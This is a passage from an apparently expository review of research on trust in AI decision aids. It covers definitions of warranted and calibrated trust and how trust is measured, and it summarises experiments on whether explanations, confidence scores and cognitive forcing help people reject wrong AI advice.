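| Disclosed possible bias | 55.2% | 21.8% | 77.0% |

Disclosing possible bias raised appropriate trust by about 13 percentage points over the basic explanation, but raised good choices by only 2.5 points. A researcher who measured only choices would have found almost no effect. That would be an important omission only if it matters that people hold the right belief when they make the right choice.

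### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a definition that separates the two doctors. They define trust as a belief that a model will keep to a contract, meaning any explicit or unspoken agreement about what the model should do. For example, a contract might be that the model's predictions are correct or that it doesn't discriminate. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust.

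Jacovi and colleagues give the example of unwarranted trust in which a user trusts a system because its interface is attractive. Developers with large budgets can afford both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if the developers made the model worse without changing the interface, the user would trust it just as much. The second doctor's trust is of this kind. It did no harm while the model was good, but Jacovi and colleagues still count it as unwarranted.

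One proposed test of whether trust is warranted is to measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Many experiments on calibration already vary a system's reliability in this way. Researchers could also change the interface and leave the model alone, to find out whether users are responding to something irrelevant.

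The size of the change in trust is a doubtful measure of whether trust is warranted. A doctor who overreacts to a small fall in accuracy would appear to have more warranted trust than one who adjusts correctly. Trust can also rise and fall closely with accuracy while being too high throughout. Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but a user can have good grounds for trust without having the correct level of it, and vice versa.

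The timing of the change matters too. A doctor who trusts the model because of a published trial won't react if researchers secretly weaken it after the trial. The doctor still had good grounds for trust, because a trial of the weaker model would have given worse results. The definition allows for this, since it only requires that a change in trustworthiness could in theory affect trust. An experiment would have to weaken the model before the trial to show that effect.

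Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from how the model performs, for example in a trial or over years of use. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it, so a trial on adults is weak grounds for trusting the model with children. Intrinsic trust comes from how the model reaches its answers. It requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. Explanations can provide grounds for intrinsic trust, but not to everyone. A coloured patch over the break means little to a user who can't recognise a break on an X-ray, and a patch that misrepresents the model's reasoning gives even an expert no good grounds for trust.

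### Trust in a model that is often wrong

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people can have reason to trust a model that is right only half the time on a two-option task. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals it, users can anticipate when the model will be correct, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that users have access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

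For example, suppose a hospital has two X-ray scanners and tests a model on 50 images from each. The model is right on 45 images from the first scanner. A software fault swaps its two answers on images from the second, so it is right on only 5 of those. Its overall accuracy is 50%, and a doctor who knew nothing else would ignore it. A doctor who knew about the fault could accept the predictions for the first scanner, reverse those for the second and decide correctly on 90 of the 100 images. That is ten more than a doctor would get right by following the usual X-ray model without being able to spot its errors.

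This doctor seems to trust the model on images from the first scanner and distrust it on images from the second, with good grounds for both. It is odd to call both attitudes trust. The example still shows that low overall accuracy doesn't make a model useless. Supporters of the binary test would agree, because this doctor would score very well on it. The argument adds that the doctor would do so because of knowing something about the model, not just because of skill at reading X-rays.

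An experiment suggests that people rarely discover such a pattern unaided. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not. One was right 97% of the time. Another always gave the opposite label, so it was right 3% of the time but just as predictable. Anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 97% of the time. Yet participants trusted it less and rated it as much less predictable (about 2.0 on average, compared with 3.0 for the first). They had seen only 15 tweets and nobody had told them about the reversal, so the result doesn't rule out that they could have learned to use the classifier.

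### Beliefs, intentions and actions

The review by Mehrotra and colleagues shows how much researchers disagree about whether trust is a belief. From 1,697 search results covering 2012 to mid-2022, they selected 65 papers that defined and studied appropriate trust or a similar concept. The most common term was "calibrated trust" (16 papers), followed by "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). One definition requires the user to have *justified* beliefs about the system. Another is the user's score on a binary test, and a third, from work on robots, depends on whether people give the robot the jobs it does better.

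Mehrotra and colleagues sort these concepts using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, which separates beliefs, intentions and actions. They classify appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust as beliefs, well-placed and responsible trust as intentions, and justified trust as action. A doctor could have the right beliefs and intentions but still act wrongly. She might know how accurate the X-ray model is with children and intend to check all its predictions for them, but accept them unchecked at the end of a long shift.

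Their own definition is weaker than the view that trust needs good grounds. Like calibration, it requires only that the user's belief be correct. They expect most warranted trust to be appropriate, but they allow that trust can be appropriate without clear evidence. By that standard, the second doctor's trust was appropriate until the update.

The 65 papers also differ in what they measure:

| Measure of appropriate trust | Share of papers |
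|---|---|
| Self-report, such as a questionnaire | About 40% |
| Behaviour | About 26% |
| Both | About 20% |
| No user study with such a measure | 14% |

Only the papers in the third row, about 13 of the 65, could detect when people said one thing and did another.

### Distrust as a separate attitude

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, argue that trust and distrust may be separate, although most questionnaires and scores treat distrust as the low end of trust. They draw on Lewicki and others (1998), who link trust to expecting benefit and distrust to expecting harm. A doctor who has never used the X-ray model has little of either. A doctor who has watched it miss several breaks has low trust and high distrust. A third doctor, who uses the model every day and watches closely for its mistakes, might have a lot of both.

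If trust is a belief that needs good grounds, lowering trust is a poor remedy for overtrust. Visser and colleagues point out that people who trust a system less will rely on it less even when it is correct. Users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a particular answer. In signal detection terms, lower trust raises the threshold for accepting predictions, while distrust directed at wrong predictions improves sensitivity.

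The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is thin. Visser and colleagues cite a 2004 study of websites offering expert advice, in which people's general tendency to distrust was a better predictor of how risky they found a site than their general tendency to trust. They acknowledge that direct tests are scarce and that much of the literature repeats common-sense assumptions.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust from an absence of trust. They regard distrust as the opposite of trust, a belief that the model will *not* keep its contract, so somebody with no opinion of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it. This view can explain some cases in which a person seems to both trust and distrust the same system. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones.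 Hoffman trusts the program for one job and distrusts it for another. Before concluding that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, researchers would need to show that people can both trust and distrust a program for the same job.

### Something at stake

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, meaning that the user must see a bad outcome as possible and want to avoid it. If people already know the answer, or don't care whether they get it right, asking whether they trust the model reveals little. By this standard, the experiment in which students watched a system label cats and dogs didn't measure trust, although it did measure how accurate they thought the system was.

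Many tasks fail this test. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven language datasets that researchers use to study explanations, and asked whether each task took a person considerable effort and whether a mistake would matter. Only two or three met both conditions, including one that involved working out a medical trial's results from a scientific article.

Mehrotra and colleagues found some risk in 78% of the user studies they reviewed, but it was usually mild. In 46% of studies, people won and lost points, and in 22% their pay depended on their performance. Only one study used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling.

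Higher stakes may also change how people respond to explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people agreed to a request more often when it came with a reason, even an empty one. When agreeing had larger consequences, an informative reason worked better than an empty one. An empty explanation could therefore persuade people in an experiment with a few cents at stake but not a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home.

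The person who takes the risk isn't always the person who uses the model. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system. A loan officer risks lending to somebody who won't repay, while an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. The officer could have good grounds for trusting the system even if the applicant has none.

### What questionnaires measure

If trust is a belief, asking people about it seems the obvious way to measure it, but it is hard to ensure that a questionnaire is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles that measured trust in AI with multi-item questionnaires. Thirteen gave no clear definition of trust. Another thirteen started from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust between people, and the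 rest used various others.

The questions varied as well. Aquilino and colleagues separate cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds. All but two of the studies asked about at least one cognitive quality, and 24 asked about affective ones, such as benevolence or care. A doctor might find the X-ray model highly competent and have no idea how to rate its benevolence. The doctor's average score would then depend on how many questions of each sort the questionnaire contained, so scores from two questionnaires aren't comparable just because both say "trust" at the top. (The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so these counts may not hold for the whole field.)

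In their experiment with tweets, Papenmeier and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. They analysed data from 286 people, who first labelled 15 tweets alone and then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's advice. Some saw the four words that most influenced the classifier, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. Afterwards they filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. The behavioural measure was how often people changed their label to match the classifier when this took them away from the truth, as a share of the opportunities to do so. These are the results for the classifier that was right 97% of the time:

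| Explanation | Self-reported trust | Followed the classifier away from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6% |
| Most influential words | 2.7 | 36% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 17% |

The people who reported the most trust were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people answer a questionnaire attentively but may respond to advice without much thought.

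There are more ordinary explanations. The classifier was so accurate that each participant had at most one chance to follow it into a mistake. With about 32 people in each group, 36% is around eleven people and 6% is around two. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable. The questionnaire includes items about general readiness to trust and familiarity with automated systems, which an explanation can hardly change, so averaging them in makes the explanation's effect look smaller. The two measures also concern different things, since someone can think well of a classifier overall and still catch its one mistake.

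The disagreement shows that neither measure can replace the other, but it doesn't show which one measures trust. Even a valid questionnaire of this sort wouldn't settle the main question, because it measures how much people trust a system, not why they trust it.

### Accurate but unfair systems

People have grounds for trusting one another besides competence. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman listed benevolence and integrity alongside ability, and defined integrity as keeping to principles that the other person accepts. Jacovi and colleagues account for such grounds by allowing many contracts. They suggest drawing these from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which cover privacy, fairness and accountability as well as accuracy.

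The policing experiment by Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues raises the question of what to do when these grounds conflict. Twelve retired Dutch police officers, and then 180 members of the public, chose where to send patrols with the help of an AI assistant. No type of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust. Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust than the others (61 compared with 41, on a scale from −100 to 100) but didn't make better decisions. This is weak evidence, since each group had only about three officers. One officer wrote that "even explanations will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system".

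The experiment can't show whether that officer was right. The researchers set aside the ethics of predictive policing, and they decided themselves which locations counted as correct, because nobody can prove which ones are correct in real life. But the objection is serious. The paper cites research by Ensign and others on feedback loops, in which software keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate.

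Suppose two districts have the same number of burglaries, but police patrol the first more heavily and so record 60 burglaries there and 20 in the second. Software trained on these records predicts more burglaries in the first district, the police send more patrols there, and the next set of records matches the prediction. The software is accurate when measured against the records. If trust is scored against that accuracy, an officer who rejects the software's advice because it is unfair to the first district would count as trusting the software too little.

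In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the software meets a contract to predict what police will record but not a contract to treat districts equally. The officer can have warranted trust in the software on the first contract and warranted distrust on the second. This describes the conflict clearly, but whether the officer should follow the advice still depends on how much fairness matters compared with the other aims of policing.

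Explanations of single predictions are also poor evidence on this point, because this kind of unfairness is a pattern across many predictions. An officer who sees a sensible reason for each patrol might never notice it. Jacovi and colleagues raise a similar problem with tests that ask users to predict a model's output case by case. These tests can't show whether the model satisfies contracts about privacy or about its predictions as a whole.

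### The case for judging decisions

Researchers who prefer behavioural tests can accept much of this and still argue that studies should score decisions instead of beliefs. A patient with a broken wrist needs the right decision, whatever the doctor believed about the model. Decisions are also easier to compare across studies than questionnaire scores, since two researchers can agree that a doctor accepted 16 of 20 erroneous predictions. After their policing experiment, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues themselves recommended that public bodies judge AI by the quality of decisions rather than by users' reported trust.

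Behavioural tests can also account for fairness if researchers change what counts as a good decision. They could score patrol choices by how evenly police treat the districts as well as by how many burglaries the patrols prevent. Somebody would have to decide how much each aim counts, but any judgement about whether the software deserves trust also requires that decision.

The reply is weaker when conditions change. Before the update, the two doctors made identical decisions, so the hospital could not have told from those decisions that one doctor would keep following a failing model. But it could find this out without measuring beliefs, by applying the three-step test from Jacovi and colleagues to decisions. The hospital would give both doctors a practice set of old X-rays with a weakened version of the model and see who stops following it. The practice set would have to include whatever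 the first doctor relies on, such as the monthly review of errors, or both doctors might keep following the weakened model.

That test could not distinguish a doctor who trusts the model blindly from one who follows it only because the hospital requires it, since both would keep accepting the weakened model's predictions. The hospital would have to ask doctors why they accept the predictions, because training might help a doctor who trusts the model too much but would not help one who already knows that it is failing and isn't allowed to overrule it.

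## Whether explanations improve appropriate trust in controlled experiments

Explanations can improve decisions by helping people tell a system's correct advice from its wrong advice, or just by making them agree with it more often. Researchers who separate the two effects have mostly found that explanations increase agreement with the system. The main exceptions are tasks where the explanation lets people quickly check the answer.

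### The used-car experiment

The 240 participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings for which the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read a short explanation by the same model. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

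Explanations raised the share of right decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw the separate assessments. The researchers call this share appropriate reliance, and it is the same as the score on a binary test.

Participants accepted more of the correct advice, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They rejected 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The table shows what this means for 100 listings:

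| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 62.4 | 65.4 |

The overall score rose because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. By agreeing with the advice more often, participants made about 3.5 more right decisions where it was correct and about 0.6 fewer where it was wrong. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised the score by 1.2 points instead of 3.

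The experiment doesn't rule out a slight improvement in discrimination. The *d′* calculated from these figures rises from 0.27 to 0.35, but the researchers found that the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. The overall gain is also uncertain, because although it was significant in a one-sided test for improvement (*p* = 0.025), it averaged about 2.9 points, less than the 3.7 points the experiment could reliably detect.

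Whether these participants came to rely on the AI more appropriately depends on the standard. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two. The outcome-graded standard, which the binary test uses, judges reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. The strategy-graded standard requires people to accept advice whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Fok and Weld prefer the second because people don't know the outcome when they decide. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and an AI recommends lending to both, but only one repays. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate for the one who repaid and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

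The used-car participants probably improved by the strategy-graded standard. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases. If they had accepted all of the advice, 75% of their decisions would have been right, compared with 66.9% in the best group. But if accepting everything is the best strategy available, the person contributes nothing to the decision.

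### Complementarity

Many researchers therefore set a higher target called complementarity, which means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues require it for appropriate reliance. A doctor who improves from 70 right decisions to 76 with the X-ray model's help has benefited from it, but the pair falls short of complementarity if the model alone would have made 80.

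Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at studies in which explanations had seemed to improve people's decisions. None had shown complementarity. These are four of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
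| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

With gaps as wide as those in the first two rows, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy, even if it tells them nothing about whether the AI is right. Such experiments can't show whether an explanation helped people understand when to trust the AI unless the researchers also report what happened when the AI was wrong.

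Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have also been discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises two. One covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The other found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. These averages can still hide large differences, because explanations may help in some tasks and do harm in others.

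### Explanations compared with confidence scores

A confidence score is a simpler way to help users decide case by case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers read profiles from US census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer first, then decided whether to use the AI's. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, a much smaller gap than in the studies of fake reviews.

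Half the workers saw a confidence score showing how often the AI was right on similar people ("*N* times out of 10"). They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas workers without the score used it about equally often at every level. Confidence scores therefore matched workers' reliance much more closely to the AI's reliability. But they didn't make workers more accurate, because workers' own judgement was less accurate than the AI even when the AI was unsure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more if people and the AI found different cases difficult.

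Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations, using a bar chart that showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had pushed the prediction up or down. They hoped that people would see a chart without any dominant bars as a sign that the prediction was uncertain. But people who saw the charts used the AI's predictions about equally often whatever its confidence, and their accuracy was no better. This is weak evidence against explanations because each group had only nine people.

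Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with about 100 people in each group. They chose cases for three tasks so that the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, people decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. The third used logic questions from the US law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Every group that had the AI saw its confidence. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

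In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's confidence scores without explanations achieved complementarity, meaning they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. When highlights supporting the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone in any task.

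For beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, two opposite effects that were hidden in the averages. For book reviews, the explanations seemed to help when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because people found most of its mistakes on books obvious and learned to rely on it less.

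The logic questions were a particularly hard test because even wrong advice came with a competent argument. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, in the style of the textbook that explained the right answers. A person who judged the explanation by how sensible it sounded had little chance of noticing that the advice was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even on the 25 reviews in each set where the AI was least confident, it was right on 18, so to benefit from their doubts, people had to work out which seven answers were wrong.

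### Misleading ratings

Users' opinions of an explanation can be a misleading guide to how well it helps them notice an AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave advice with one of two explanations: a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, or four meals it had identified as similar. People were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals, but they trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients.

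In a separate experiment with the same meals, participants knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer, a common test of whether users understand a system. These participants instead trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Because the task changed people's preference, a researcher who ran only the prediction task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which explanation users would trust when making decisions.

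Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, while people making a decision can just glance at the advice. If so, an explanation that works in a test of understanding may fail in ordinary use because people hardly read it.

### Making people think first

If people ignore explanations, one remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that users have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and others, 2021) tested three such designs on another food task. Participants had to find the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. Some had to click a button to see the AI's advice, some had to make their own decision first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, and another group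 had no AI. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and the study analysed data from 199 people.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first clearly helped people resist wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups with AI. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people who had to think first found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw everything at once. This small loss on the 75% of meals where the AI was right nearly cancelled the large gain on the 25% where it was wrong. The result is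 the reverse of the used-car result, with better detection of errors and hardly any change in overall accuracy.

We can learn little about the explanations from these results, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. The results do show that attention matters, although more for some people than others. The researchers measured need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people with a high score made the best complete choice (the right ingredient and the best replacement) 11% of the time if they had to think first and 2% if they saw everything at once. For people with a low score, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The high scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

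Designers can also make people think by explaining only part of a suggested solution. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

Full explanations can increase excessive reliance on a system by making it easier to finish quickly. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a strategy game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations had the benefit of saving people time, but they did not reduce excessive reliance on the system and sometimes increased it.

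### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often sensibly ignore explanations because reading one may take as much effort as doing the task. People who want to save effort will then accept the advice without reading the explanation, and those who want to be right may as well work out the answer themselves. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice much easier than solving the problem.

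They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

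The first study used small, medium and large mazes. In the small ones, people could easily find the exit themselves, and the highlighted path that served as the explanation did not change how often they accepted wrong advice. It made no clear difference in the medium mazes either. In the large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced this overreliance and improved accuracy. All the mazes used the same kind of explanation, but tracing a path was much easier than searching for one only when the maze was large.

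A second study replaced the line with written directions for the same path, such as "left, left, up, right", which participants had to follow step by step with their eyes. They accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who had no explanation. So giving people the same information doesn't reduce overreliance if using it is laborious. The written directions didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

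The researchers then made errors easier to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong answers, so the true rate could well be above zero. More importantly, marking the AI's mistakes in blue requires a way to detect them. A program can check whether a line crosses a wall, but no such program exists for a faint break in a bone. If one did, the hospital would use it to correct the model.

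In the fourth study, participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. They accepted wrong advice less often when the reward was larger. This suggests that overreliance is more a choice about whether to make the effort to check than a fixed habit. Experiments with small rewards may therefore overestimate how often people would accept wrong advice when the stakes are high.

### The verification account

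Fok and Weld propose a more general rule, that an explanation leads to complementarity only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the answer is correct. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The large mazes are problems of this kind.

Their account explains why explanations that look alike can have different effects. Suppose an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The user still has to read the whole review to check the label, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

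On this account, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. A complete list of a model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking an X-ray. A proof the AI constructed afterwards could be unfaithful to its original reasoning and still show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations are valuable for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model during development.

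Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If explanations let the person recognise all of the AI's correct answers, the person can accept those and decide the rest alone. The expected accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, higher than either achieves separately. If the person could not check the AI's answers, they should ignore them.

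To support their account, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let users verify the answer, and all five showed complementarity. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and 21 of those showed no complementarity. In the remaining three, people also achieved complementarity with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so it is not clear that the explanations helped.

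The match is impressive but less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement about where each explanation belongs. A fairer test would classify explanations before running the experiment. Fok and Weld suggest a suitable experiment, in which an AI picks the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing only the path to the chosen exit won't produce complementarity, because the user still can't compare it with the others, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will.

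Example-based explanations are harder to fit to the account. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud while making decisions with an AI. Feature-based explanations led them to rely too much on wrong predictions and didn't improve their performance over working without AI. Example-based explanations reduced overreliance and helped produce complementarity. Similar cases can be strong evidence that an answer is right, as the labelled photographs were in the leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues, but they don't prove it. Comparison with examples could count as partial verification, which would fit the account, but the account predicts nothing if every successful explanation is classified as partial verification after the fact.

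### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which makes it more important to distinguish explanations that help people check an answer from those that only persuade them to accept it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that the explanations it tested failed to help people catch errors because they described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A buyer could read that the mileage justified the price and find this plausible without learning what similar cars cost. Lack of time is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the interface made participants spend at least 20 seconds on every listing.

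The separate assessments in that experiment showed persuasion more clearly. When the assessment of the photographs agreed with the assessment of the technical details, seeing both raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no sign that the advice was right, because the researchers had set the overall advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants seem to have treated the assessments as independent evidence, although both came from the same model.

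When the two assessments disagreed, showing people the disagreement barely changed how often they rejected wrong advice (46.7%, compared with 46.2% when they couldn't see the disagreement). They had no way of knowing whether disagreement made an error more likely, and in this experiment it didn't. Showing disagreement might help more in a system where it does predict errors, especially if users are told that it does.

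Some flaws in a language model's explanation can be useful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises earlier research which found that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on incorrect answers. Readers can check whether an explanation contradicts itself without any outside knowledge. The two-sided arguments in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues may have worked similarly.

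Letting people ask questions may also help. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table used interactive explanations, one of them for multiple-choice questions about long texts. In another study they list, fixed written arguments about long documents did not produce complementarity. Readers who can ask where the evidence is in the text can check the argument against it, but interaction takes time, and people may use it to seek support for an answer they already favour.

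### Conditions under which explanations have helped

Explanations have most clearly helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the problem and when the system's errors were visible in the explanation. The user must also know enough to recognise those errors. Anyone can see that a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but many tasks require more knowledge.

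Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, varied how much participants knew about the subject by comparing two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest consisted mainly of spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. In the main experiments, each participant made 32 predictions, answering before and after seeing the AI's prediction, and saw either no explanation or one of four types.

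*Are Explanations Helpful?* sets three aims for explanations: to improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain and support calibrated trust. On its forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On its crime task, showing how much each feature had contributed to a prediction achieved more of them than the other types of explanation did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change, did not seem to improve calibrated trust even there, although they are supposed to resemble how people explain things to each other.

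This is a limited success for explanations that don't allow verification. A list of contributing features can't prove that a defendant will reoffend, because that also depends on events nobody can foresee. A knowledgeable user can still see from the list that the model has given too much weight to something irrelevant. But better calibrated trust doesn't necessarily produce complementarity, and Fok and Weld include results on both tasks among those that didn't show it.

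The X-ray model's explanations would meet these conditions for only some predictions. When the model predicts "fracture" and the coloured patch covers a clear break, a doctor can confirm the answer in seconds. If the patch covers healthy bone, the doctor must still examine the rest of the wrist. When the model predicts "no fracture", no patch can rule out a break elsewhere, so the doctor has to read the whole image. The explanation would therefore be least useful for catching missed fractures.

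## Whether the results hold for professionals and systems in use

Most experiments on explanations recruit members of the public for short tasks with small rewards, and the experimenters know every right answer in advance. A doctor has years of training, may harm a patient by accepting a wrong prediction, and may not find out about the mistake for weeks. Training should help doctors notice errors, and so should higher stakes, since people in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted wrong advice less often when more money depended on it. But time pressure and slow feedback should make errors harder to notice.

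Errors are also far more common in experiments than in a good system at work. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians diagnosed 16 written cases. Half of the physicians had an AI's list of ten suggestions, which lacked the right diagnosis in eight of the cases. If a hospital's model is right in 98 of 100 cases and a doctor uses it for 20 patients a day, the doctor will meet an error about every two and a half days, and researchers would have to record about 2,500 cases to collect 50 errors. A doctor who meets so few errors may stop looking for them, so experiments with frequent errors probably overestimate how often doctors would catch the errors of such a system.

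Some experiments test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep the study short, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped anyone reject wrong advice.

### Clinicians and diagnostic explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations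 of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
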